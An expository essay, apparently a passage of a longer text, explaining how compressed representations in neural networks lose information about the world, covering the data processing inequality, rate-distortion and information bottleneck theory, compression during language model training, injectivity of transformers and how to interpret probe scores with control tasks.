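# How compressed representations in neural networks lose track of the world, and how the loss can be detected

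## What it means for a compressed representation to be faithful

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this in stages called layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list the previous layer produced. The list a layer produces for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a score, called the training objective, that measures how bad the outputs are on a collection of examples. Nobody picks the representations by hand, so they take whatever form helped to lower the score.

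A neural network usually represents its input as a compressed vector, which keeps some distinctions between inputs and drops others. Anyone who relies on this vector, for instance to check whether a driving system has detected a pedestrian, needs to know whether it still matches the situation that produced the input.

Digital photographs involve the same trade-off. When a phone saves a picture as a JPEG file, an encoder turns the picture into a shorter string of bits, and a decoder turns the string back into a picture when the file is opened. The coding is lossy, because the encoder discards detail that people would hardly notice and the decoder cannot restore it. JPEG dates from the 1990s and still dominates the web, as Hofer and Böhme (2026) note in *When the Codec Hallucinates*, but newer methods replace the hand-designed encoder and decoder with trained neural networks. In one of their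 examples, such a method compressed a photograph of a crowd in Paris to 0.17 bits per pixel. The people on the stairs are no longer recognisable and the people on the grass have disappeared, yet the picture looks clean. A badly compressed JPEG has visible blocks and blur, so viewers can tell that something is wrong. When Hofer and Böhme had 115 people compare originals with compressed versions, participants often mistook changes like those in the Paris photograph for deliberate editing.

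In a neural network, the layers up to a chosen point act as an encoder. The rest of the network, or a separate program, acts as a decoder when it reads a fact from the vector those layers produce.

### From the world to the representation

A network never receives the world itself. Some state of the world, $S$, produces an input $X$ by way of a camera, a keyboard or a clerk filling in a form, and the network computes a representation $Z$ from $X$:

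$$S \rightarrow X \rightarrow Z$$

The arrows mean that $Z$ depends on $S$ only through $X$. Mutual information, written $I(S;X)$, is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $S$. For any chain of this shape the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(S;Z) \le I(S;X)$$

The representation can carry no more information about the world than the input did. The proof is short. The information that $X$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $S$ splits in two ways:

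$$I(S;X) + I(S;Z \mid X) = I(S;Z) + I(S;X \mid Z)$$

For someone who already has $X$, the representation adds nothing about $S$, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) runs this argument down a whole stack of layers, for information about which features belong to which object, and concludes that no layer can hold more of it than the layer before. (The result concerns whole layers. In a language model, the vector at a single word can gain information as the text is processed, because it draws on the vectors at other words.)

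The same algebra separates two places where contact with the world can go missing. Write $H(S \mid Z)$ for the uncertainty about $S$ that remains for someone who holds only the representation. Then

$$H(S \mid Z) = H(S \mid X) + I(S;X \mid Z)$$

The first term on the right is the loss between the world and the data, and the second is the loss between the data and the representation. *Information mechanics* (2026) similarly distinguishes the ambiguity of the observations, which the encoder cannot change, from the loss that encoding adds.

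Suppose a parcel is in one of eight lockers, all equally likely, so there are three bits of uncertainty about its location. The lockers are arranged in four rows of two. A badly placed camera shows the row but not the column, so the image carries two bits. An encoder then keeps only whether the row is in the upper or lower half, which is one bit. Of the two missing bits, the camera lost one and the encoder lost the other. Retraining the encoder could recover the row but not the column, because the image doesn't show the column.

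### Faithful for which purpose

A street map leaves out nearly everything about a town except the street names, which streets meet, and roughly how far apart the junctions are. That is enough for someone walking to the station, but not for a cyclist trying to avoid steep hills, because two streets that look identical on the map may differ by fifty metres of climb. This omission doesn't make the map defective, and adding contours, drains and trees would make it worse for the walker.

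Dropping detail can even make a representation more useful. Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of two slightly different recordings of one song. Exact copies of the two recordings might have almost no bits in common, but a format that discards the unimportant differences places the recordings close together.

Fidelity is how well a decoder can recover a stated variable of the world from a representation, on a stated distribution of inputs. The question "is this representation faithful?" is therefore incomplete without both the variable and the distribution.

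Take the variable first. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) states a condition for a representation $T$ of observations $O$ to be usable for a variable $Y$:

$$p(Y \mid O) \approx p(Y \mid T)$$

Predictions of $Y$ from the representation $T$ should match predictions from the full observations. When they match exactly, statisticians call $T$ a sufficient statistic for $Y$. In the locker example, the encoder's single bit is sufficient for "upper or lower half" but not for "which row". This condition compares the representation only with the observations, so an encoder can satisfy it perfectly while $Y$ remains uncertain because the camera was in the wrong place. To be faithful to the world, the representation also needs observations that carry enough information about $Y$.

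*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) builds the dependence on purpose into the network's design. An encoder reduces an observation to a few numbers, and a second network must answer questions from those numbers alone. The representation is sufficient if it supports the right answers. The paper proves a minimum for how many numbers this takes, which depends on how many independent quantities affect the answers. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, is the special case where the question never changes.

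A measure of faithfulness designed for a specific purpose can differ greatly from ordinary accuracy, as a financial example shows. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a language model reads a source document and assigns probabilities to three labels (bear, neutral and bull), then does the same with a summary of the document. The summary has high fidelity if the two sets of probabilities are close. A summary could therefore get a date wrong and still have high fidelity, if the error didn't change the probabilities much. Leaving out a single sentence, such as a profit warning, could make fidelity low even if the summary copied the rest of the document word for word.

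Fidelity depends just as much on the distribution of inputs. A map that predates a suburb is useful for trips within the old centre but useless for trips to the suburb, so its overall fidelity depends on the mix of trips. One must also choose an error measure and decide how much error to accept for each bit saved, a tradeoff studied in rate-distortion theory. A fidelity figure is close to meaningless without the variable, inputs and error measure it is based on.

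### Absent, inaccessible and unused information

Three kinds of fault can prevent a fact about the world from affecting a network's output as it should, and each has its own remedy.

The information may be absent, meaning that no decoder could recover it. For example, the computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox machines altered numbers in documents he scanned, sometimes turning a 6 into an 8, as Digital Trends' *Changing numbers* reported. Graham Cluley's *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents* relays Kriesel's explanation that the machine saved space by keeping a dictionary of small image patches and reusing a stored patch when a new one looked similar enough. Once the scanner has replaced a 6 with the patch for an 8, the shape of the 6 is gone from the file, and better software for reading the file cannot recover it. A column total elsewhere on the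 page might still reveal the error, in which case the information is not absent from the page as a whole. When information is absent, recovering it requires a different encoder or more data.

Information is inaccessible when it is present but only a complex or costly decoder could get it out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, and an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could read them. A real eavesdropper learns almost nothing. To capture the difference, Xu and colleagues measure information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer is able to run:

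$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise (negative log-probability) that any predictor in the set can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest that any of them can achieve without $X$. If the set contains every possible predictor, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information. For a limited set, the data processing inequality no longer holds. For example, decrypting a message greatly increases its usable information about the plans without increasing its mutual information with them.

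This also explains why people build networks with many layers, even though a layer can lose information but never add it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gives the example of BERT, a language model whose vectors provably contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence but are far more useful in practice. *Before the Choice* (2026) likewise treats hidden states as holding no knowledge beyond the complete input. The remaining question is how the network organises the knowledge it was given.

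The BERT result complicates the category of absence, because a network that gives every distinct input its own vector has strictly lost nothing, however tangled the vectors are. A fact is strictly absent only if the encoder maps inputs that differ in that fact to the same vector, or if noise and rounding make their vectors indistinguishable. Experiments usually cannot distinguish absence from severe inaccessibility because they try only some decoders, so a failure to decode a fact is weaker evidence of its absence than it seems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that restricting the predictor may hide information that is present but hard to extract.

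Information is unused when a decoder can recover it but the model's output does not depend on it. Researchers usually test whether information can be recovered by training a probe, a small predictor that reads a chosen variable from a network's representations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) collected trials on which a language model had picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates, and trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict the right one. In one condition the probe was correct 73.9% of the time, 37 times chance. The final layer often still held the right answer in a simple form, even though the model gave a different one.

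*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) found a comparable gap for rhetorical parallelism, the repetition of a structure across phrases. On a retrieval score from 0 to 1, a probe on the small open model LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 0.93, while asking the model directly yielded 0.18. This is weaker evidence of disuse than the first result, because a model this small may also have trouble following the instructions. The paper found no such gap for parallels between narratives, where both methods scored about 0.35.

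Conversely, a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can find. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished, so its success is evidence about the vectors, but not about what the model does with them. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested for use by erasing a property from the representation and checking whether the model's predictions changed, and found that a high probe score did not imply use. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that unchanged behaviour does not prove the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route.

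### What "drift" refers to

The discussion so far has assumed that the chain from world to representation does not change. Writers use the word "drift" for several ways in which a representation that once worked well stops doing so, and the vocabulary is loose. The phrase "fidelity decay", for example, comes from online essays and has no standard technical measure. *Measuring Semantic Fidelity* (Jacobs, 2025) offers only "initial operational heuristics". Physicists also use the phrase, but for an unrelated quantity in quantum mechanics, which Gorin, Prosen and colleagues review in *Dynamics of Loschmidt echoes and fidelity decay*.

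Drift can mean that the encoder changes. Further training moves the directions along which a network stores its features, and Barez and colleagues report that a probe trained on one checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at one point in training) performs worse on another. The network may still be as capable as before, and its components can even swap roles while carrying out the same algorithm. If a probe's score falls after an update, the only problem may be that the probe is out of date.

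A representation can also lose track of the world when the encoder stays fixed but the way the world produces data changes. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a network or probe was trained on and those it now receives. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025) describes models that perform well where they were developed but collapse at a new hospital. At a large academic centre, a diagnostic code for dementia may rest on brain imaging, a specialist's evaluation and neuropsychological tests. In a rural hospital's emergency department, a hurried doctor may enter the same code. The model computes the same vector from the code in both places, but at the rural hospital the vector is weaker evidence about the patient. The fault is in the chain's link from $S$ to $X$, so inspecting the network's parameters would not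 reveal it.

Drift can also mean that errors accumulate from step to step, even when neither the encoder nor the world changes. This happens when a system's output becomes its next input. Jama compares it to the telephone game, where each player faithfully repeats what they heard but the last message barely resembles the first. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) models a simple case in which an idealised summariser multiplies the similarity to the original by a constant factor $D$ at each step, leaving $D^N$ after $N$ steps. With $D = 0.95$, few readers would notice the loss in a single summary, but only about 0.60 of the similarity remains after ten steps and about 0.36 after twenty. Real systems need not lose a constant share each time, but the example shows why even a careful test of one step can miss the problem.

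## What an efficient lossy code keeps and discards

An encoder with limited capacity has to drop something, and what it should drop depends on what counts as an error. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, makes this exact. The rate of a code is the number of bits its representation carries about the input, $I(X;Z)$. Its distortion is the average error in what a decoder rebuilds from $Z$. For each level of distortion $D$ that the user will accept, there is a lowest possible rate:

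$$R(D) = \min_{p(z \mid x)\,:\; \mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})] \le D} I(X;Z)$$

The encoder $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of each representation $z$ given the input $x$. $\hat{X}$ is the decoder's reconstruction, $d$ is the chosen error measure, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs.

A record of 1,000 fair coin flips takes 1,000 bits. Suppose the user can live with 11% of the flips being wrong. The minimum falls to $1 - h(0.11)$ bits per flip, where

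$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. That comes to about 500 bits in total. The obvious way to halve the storage is to write down half the flips and guess the others, but this gets 25% of them wrong. A good code spreads the error more cleverly than that.

The best code for a picture depends on how error is measured. If error is measured as the difference between pixels, a code for the Paris photograph should use bits on grass and stonework. If an error is a face that nobody can recognise, most of those bits should go to the faces instead. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) is a textbook built around lossy coding. It interprets the layers of modern networks as steps of an algorithm, each of which compresses the data further.

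### The information bottleneck

A network that classifies or predicts has no need to rebuild its input. It needs to get some target $Y$ right, such as the label of a photograph or the words that follow a passage. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000, therefore replaces reconstruction error with information about the target. The best encoder is the one that minimises

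$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

The first term is the number of bits kept about the input, which should be small, and the second is the number of bits kept about the target, which should be large. $\beta$ is the most bits about the input worth keeping to gain one bit about the target.

For every $\beta$ below 1, the encoder that minimizes $I(X;Z) - \beta I(Y;Z)$ maps all inputs to a single point, so the representation carries no information about the target. The representation depends on $Y$ only through $X$, so the data processing inequality gives $I(Y;Z) \le I(X;Z)$. Each bit about the target therefore requires at least one bit about the input, which raises the objective by at least 1, while the bit about the target lowers it by only $\beta$.

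As $\beta$ grows without limit, the encoder keeps everything in the input that bears on the target, until $I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y)$. People call this the lossless end of the range, although it is lossless only about $Y$. The objective still favors dropping every other detail of the input, since those details use bits without adding information about $Y$. The result is the minimal sufficient statistic for $Y$.

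### A code for shape that also carries colour

Suppose a robot sorts blocks. Each is a cube or a ball, and each is red or blue, with all four combinations equally common. A block's appearance therefore holds two bits, and the task asks only for the shape. Four simple codes compare as follows, with $\beta = 2$ and a lower objective being better:

| What the code keeps | $I(X;Z)$ | $I(Y;Z)$ | Objective |
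|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shape and colour | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No encoder can beat the one-bit code for shape when $\beta$ is above 1. Since $I(X;Z)$ is at least $I(Y;Z)$, the objective is at least $(1-\beta)\,I(Y;Z)$. The shape of a block is one bit, so the objective can't go below $1-\beta$, the value the shape code reaches. Red cubes and blue cubes get the same code, much as a game-playing network may merge positions that call for the same moves.

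Now let colour agree with shape 90% of the time, so that nine cubes in ten are red and nine balls in ten are blue. The shape code is still optimal, by the same argument, and the encoder works exactly as before. But its output has become informative about colour:

$$I(\text{colour};Z) = 1 - h(0.1) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

The encoder kept shape but not colour. Shape and colour went together in these data, so anyone who has the code can guess "red" for a cube and "blue" for a ball and be right 90% of the time. A probe for colour would therefore appear to have found colour in the code.

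If the robot moves to a warehouse where shape and colour are unrelated, the code still carries one bit about shape but none about colour, and guesses about colour are right 50% of the time. In a third warehouse, where nine cubes in ten are blue, the code again carries 0.53 bits about colour, but someone who keeps using the old rule will be right only 10% of the time. The encoder computes the same function in all three warehouses, so failures on shifted data can arise this way without any fault in the network.

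Applying the theory to real networks requires caution because the bottleneck measures how many bits a code keeps but ignores how hard they are to compute. Finding a block's shape may require tracing its edges, while a single pixel is enough to identify its colour. With the 90% correlation, a network could use only colour and still sort nine in ten blocks correctly. The formula counts this as a poor code, because it uses a full bit to keep 0.53 bits of information about the target, but gradient descent (the small downhill steps by which training adjusts parameters) doesn't compute the formula.

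### Whether training compresses

In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that ordinary training follows the bottleneck anyway, in two phases. The representation gains information about the target in the fitting phase, then loses information about the input in the compression phase. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute over this proposal. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in 2017, in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. In 2019 Saxe and colleagues argued that the second phase can come from the choice of non-linearity, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input. Goldfeld and colleagues argued in the same year that networks can do well on new data without compressing.

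Nobody had settled whether large language models compress, partly because the measurements were too expensive. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby cut every coordinate of a representation into bins, and with 50 bins this takes 50 times the memory of the representation itself. Conklin and colleagues used a cheaper method, the soft-entropy estimator:

1. Run 10,000 passages of web text through the model. Collect the vector at every token (a word or piece of a word) in every layer, and scale each vector to length one, so that only its direction remains.
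2. Choose 100 reference directions at random.
3. Compute the cosine between each vector and each reference direction. Turn the 100 cosines into 100 probabilities that add up to one, with most of the weight on the directions nearest to the vector. A temperature setting, which depends on the number of dimensions, controls how sharply the weight concentrates.
4. Average these probabilities over all tokens in a layer and take the entropy. It is high if the vectors point in many directions and low if they crowd together. Divide by $\log 100$ to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, then average over layers.
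5. Repeat the calculation within groups of vectors that share an input, such as all the vectors at the word "bank". The overall entropy minus the average entropy within groups, with common groups counting for more, is the estimate of $I(X;Z)$. Grouping the vectors by the text that follows gives $I(Y;Z)$.

The summary score is the ratio of the two estimates:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}$$

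A ratio of 1 means that every bit the model keeps about the preceding text is also a bit about the text to come.

Ai2 develops the OLMo2 family of language models and publishes copies saved throughout training. In the version with 7 billion parameters (7B), Conklin and colleagues found both phases. Information about the following text rose first. Then, at about the point where the training loss began to flatten, information about the input fell and the model moved towards the bound. When they grouped by single tokens, the model lost input information but kept output information. When they grouped by longer stretches of context, both fell together. They attribute this to preceding and following text being nearly the same kind of thing, which makes it hard for a model to compress one without the other. The 32B model behaved like the 7B. The 1B model completed the first phase but then oscillated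 for much of training and moved slowly away from the bound.

Small size doesn't always prevent a model from compressing. SmolLM2 1.7B didn't compress, but Pythia 1.4B did, while the larger Pythia 6.9B was still expanding late in training. Both Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo2 1B. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the smaller Pythia model had less material to compress and that the larger one was undertrained. This explanation is reasonable, but it was made after the fact, and two models are too few to test it.

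Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked the effective rank of the vectors at the last token, which is roughly the number of directions they spread over. After a brief initial collapse, the effective rank grew two- to threefold and later shrank again in both OLMo2 and Pythia, even in models below 1B parameters. This further complicates the size effect, but it may not contradict the 1B result, because the vectors can crowd into fewer directions without the ratio of output to input information getting any better.

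Li and colleagues also ran a test showing that knowing a model's representations are compressed tells us little about what information it has discarded. OLMo2 7B answered 97.0% of a set of multiple-choice science questions correctly. When they kept only the ten directions along which its representations varied most, accuracy fell to 15.5%. When they instead removed those ten directions and kept everything else, accuracy was 96.6%. The model evidently relied on the many directions with little variance, which could easily be mistaken for unimportant ones.

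Comparisons between layers support the same conclusion. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance on meaning was weak near a language model's most compressed middle layers, where the particular words used had the most influence. Some earlier work had placed the model's best representations in those layers.

### What the optimality score measures

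Conklin and colleagues tested whether models whose compression is closer to optimal also perform better. They compared 47 models with public weights, using each model's combined score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The rank correlation between optimality and benchmark score was 0.52. Output information alone was almost uncorrelated with the score (0.08), and models that kept less information about individual input tokens did somewhat better (a correlation of −0.38).

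The strongest predictor of benchmark scores was preference information, with a correlation of 0.76. To measure it, the researchers took pairs of answers in which raters had preferred one to the other, and estimated how much information a model's representations contain about which was preferred. As Conklin and colleagues acknowledge, part of the correlation may arise because raters often preferred the more correct answer, so the measure partly tracks whether a model can recognise a right answer. Optimality did not predict instruction following (0.07). The 47 models come from only six families, and models in a family share data and methods, so they amount to fewer than 47 independent observations.

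The "optimal" bound is also only approximate. An exact bound would require the best possible encoder for natural language, and the researchers' numerical search for one stopped converging for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens. They instead used the straight line $I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z)$, which follows from the data processing inequality. No encoder can lie above this line, but the best one may lie well below it, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect encoder may have to keep more than one bit about the input for each bit about the target. A model's distance from the line therefore reflects both wasted bits and the difficulty of predicting text.

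The ratio also doesn't measure how much relevant information the code keeps. Suppose the robot's encoder reports the shape of a random half of the blocks and leaves the code blank for the others. The code keeps half a bit about the input, all of it about the target, so its optimality is a perfect 1, even though the robot still sorts a quarter of the blocks wrongly.

The measurement is also limited to short contexts. Most longer contexts occur only once in a sample, so nobody can estimate the entropy of the vectors that share them. Conklin and colleagues used runs of one to four tokens and regard the estimates for four as unreliable. A world model ought to hold facts from much earlier in a text, such as whether a character left the room 300 words ago, but these estimates don't cover them.

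The most important limit comes from the choice of $Y$. Because the target is text and the objective doesn't include the state of the world $S$, a good code preserves facts about the world only to the extent that they affect what people write next. Suppose a medical note records that a nurse gave an injection in the left arm. If later notes almost never depend on which arm it was, an encoder can drop this fact about the patient with almost no loss by this measure.

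Testing whether compression goes along with a better representation of the world requires knowing the world's true state. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) simulated chaotic systems with three hidden variables, turned these into ten observed numbers, and fed those to a recurrent network of 500 units with fixed random connections. They trained only a narrow layer of ten units, which had to support predictions of the next input. Because they had generated the data, they could directly compute the mutual information between the learned representation and the true hidden state.

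That information increased during training, and the prediction error fell steadily. The measure of compression compares how well the representation predicts its own next value with how well the individual units predict it. This measure fell for about the first 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and then climbed, reaching half of its eventual rise at about epoch 40. Someone who watched only this measure would have concluded early on that the representation was getting worse, when it was becoming more accurate.

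Rajpal and Goodman also trained 100 versions of the network with different settings and measured how independent the representations became of those settings. The score rose from 0.78 to 0.96, where 1 is complete independence, about 32 epochs ahead of the other measure. But it reached 0.85 even when they scrambled the targets to leave no temporal pattern to learn. Agreement among networks is therefore poor evidence that any of them has learned how the world behaves. The system was small, and neither measure is the bottleneck's $I(X;Z)$, so the experiment gives reason for caution about compression scores in general but doesn't directly test the OLMo2 results.

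### If no two prompts share a vector, what is lost?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that seems to conflict with the idea that language models discard information. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, which process text from left to right. Such a model is almost surely injective, meaning that it never gives two different prompts the same vector at the last token, the vector that determines the next word.

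The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because the parts of a transformer are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The distance can't be zero everywhere, because one can construct parameters that give the two prompts different vectors. Random initial parameters therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same vector. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the same holds for all pairs together. A step of gradient descent can't flatten a region of parameter space with volume into one without, so the probability that any two prompts share a vector stays zero during training.

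Experiments support this. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any of the models they tested. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from a model's internal vectors. Working from left to right, it tries candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors, in 28 seconds on average.

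This seems to rule out lossy compression. If $Z$ determines $X$, then $I(X;Z)$ equals the entropy of the input. Training can't reduce that, so the quantity that falls in OLMo2 must be something else.

Suppose the robot's encoder outputs 0 for a ball and 1 for a cube, and adds 0.001 if the block is red. The four kinds of block get the codes 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001. These are all different, so the encoder is injective, and someone who can read the code exactly can recover both shape and colour. Adding random noise of about 0.01 to the code leaves the shape recoverable but removes almost all the information about colour. For a reader with limited precision, the encoder has effectively discarded colour by making the difference too small to detect.

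An estimator that softly sorts vectors among 100 directions measures information at a coarse resolution, and the drop that Conklin and colleagues measured is best understood as a drop in information at that resolution. Some distinctions between inputs came to take up less of the space, but none of them necessarily vanished. The same reasoning applies to the older dispute, because an estimate that relies on bins counts vectors as compressed when they crowd together within a bin, whether or not the network has merged any of them.

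Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proved that the vectors for a finite set of prompts stay distinct under noise if each moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two of them. If they can move further, the closest pair can collide. He then rounded the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, and found no collisions at 8 bits per coordinate but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, so it can fail when vectors are rounded.

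He also compared prompts of different lengths. The distance between the closest pairs of vectors, relative to the vectors' size, stayed roughly the same. He then divided the distance between two vectors by the number of tokens in which their prompts differed, and the lowest values of this ratio were smaller for longer prompts. He takes this to suggest that each changed token has slightly less effect in a longer prompt, although no two prompts produced identical vectors before rounding.

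Even with enough precision, someone still has to find the decoder. The recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the vectors at every position in the prompt. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) sets a more practical standard and counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse. By that standard, the last vector is for now more like the encrypted message in the previous section than like readable text.

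Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information can't be the reason a probe fails. In exact arithmetic, this is true of information in the prompt, although the model's later layers may be unable to access that information or may not use it. The conclusion doesn't cover information the prompt never contained. If a prompt gives the parcel's row but not its column, even a perfect inverter can't supply the column.

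## How to read a probe score

Researchers usually want one fact from a vector, not the entire prompt that inverting it would recover. They train a probe to read that fact, such as where a city lies or whether a disc occupies a square on a board, and treat a high score as evidence that the network represents it. But the score also depends on the probe and the data, so the same score can mean very different things.

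### Running the experiment

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether Llama-2, a family of open language models, represents the locations of places. A probing experiment like theirs goes as follows:

1. Choose a variable and collect inputs for which its value is known. Gurnee and Tegmark used the names of places around the world, in the United States and in New York City, with their latitudes and longitudes.
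2. Run each name through the model and save the vector at its last token, in every layer. With $n$ names and $d$ numbers per vector, this gives a table $A$ of $n$ rows and $d$ columns for each layer.
3. Set some of the rows aside as a test set.
4. Fit a predictor to the other rows. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights $W$, and ridge regression picks the weights that minimise $\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$, where $Y$ holds the true coordinates. The second term penalises large weights, so that the probe doesn't fit accidents of the training rows.
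5. Predict the coordinates of the places in the test set and score the predictions.

A nonlinear probe replaces a linear probe's matrix with a small neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one or two hidden layers. Researchers who report the best layer of the probed network should choose it on a third set of rows, because choosing it on the test set inflates the score by favoring lucky results.

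For a variable that is a number, the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variance that the probe explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The best score for places around the world was 0.91, which means a typical error of $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$ standard deviations. If the longitudes in a sample had a standard deviation of 60 degrees, a probe with this score would typically miss by 18 degrees, so a probe with a high $R^2$ can still locate places rather imprecisely.

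For a variable with a few categories, the usual score is accuracy, the share of right answers. Accuracy needs to be compared with chance. If 90% of the squares on a board are empty, a probe that always answers "empty" is right 90% of the time.

$R^2$ is closely related to usable information, which measures what a limited set of predictors can get out of a representation. Xu and colleagues prove that it is a special case. Suppose the predictors are linear, and each one outputs a bell curve of fixed width centred on its guess. The surprise at the true value is then the squared error plus a constant. The best guess without the representation is the average, whose mean squared error is the variance of $Y$, so

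$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{MSE} = \mathrm{Var}(Y)\, R^2$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of the best linear probe. A linear probe's $R^2$ therefore estimates how much a linear reader can use, which may be little if, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, the encoding is highly nonlinear. A larger set of predictors can only find more, but it also needs more data, since the error in estimating usable information grows with the complexity of the set.

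### Probes that learn the task themselves

A language model's vector determines the prompt, so in principle a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn to compute from the vector anything the prompt determines. Such a probe's success may therefore be due to what it learned in training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed using a control task to check whether a probe is memorising. They studied probes that tag each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, using representations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag every time the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy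 on the control task.

A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP scored 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP could evidently memorise almost any labelling. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on the real task barely changed.

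Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes tagged slightly more accurately on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which alone could explain its small lead in accuracy.

Their explanation also exposes a weakness of the method, because control accuracy depends partly on how clearly the representation carries word identity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that reads a model through a prompt scored 74.48% on the control task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed the other way. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that random labels leave nothing for the representation to contribute. In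 *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that the control task hardly resembles language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the task simply memorises each word's tag.

A good control therefore has to match the shortcut available in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from chains of reasoning would succeed when patched (copied into another run of the model). States from early in a chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gave every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves any advantage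 from knowing the position but breaks the link to individual states. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on scored higher than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even a weak probe can get a high score if simple features of the input reveal the answer. A probe that places "Dallas County, Iowa" in the right part of the country may have needed only the word "Iowa". In the single-author preprint *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg proposes comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score achievable from simple features of the input alone, and the ceiling is the highest score achievable from the full input.

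Write $X$ for the full input and $O$ for the simple features. For a numerical variable $Y$,

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

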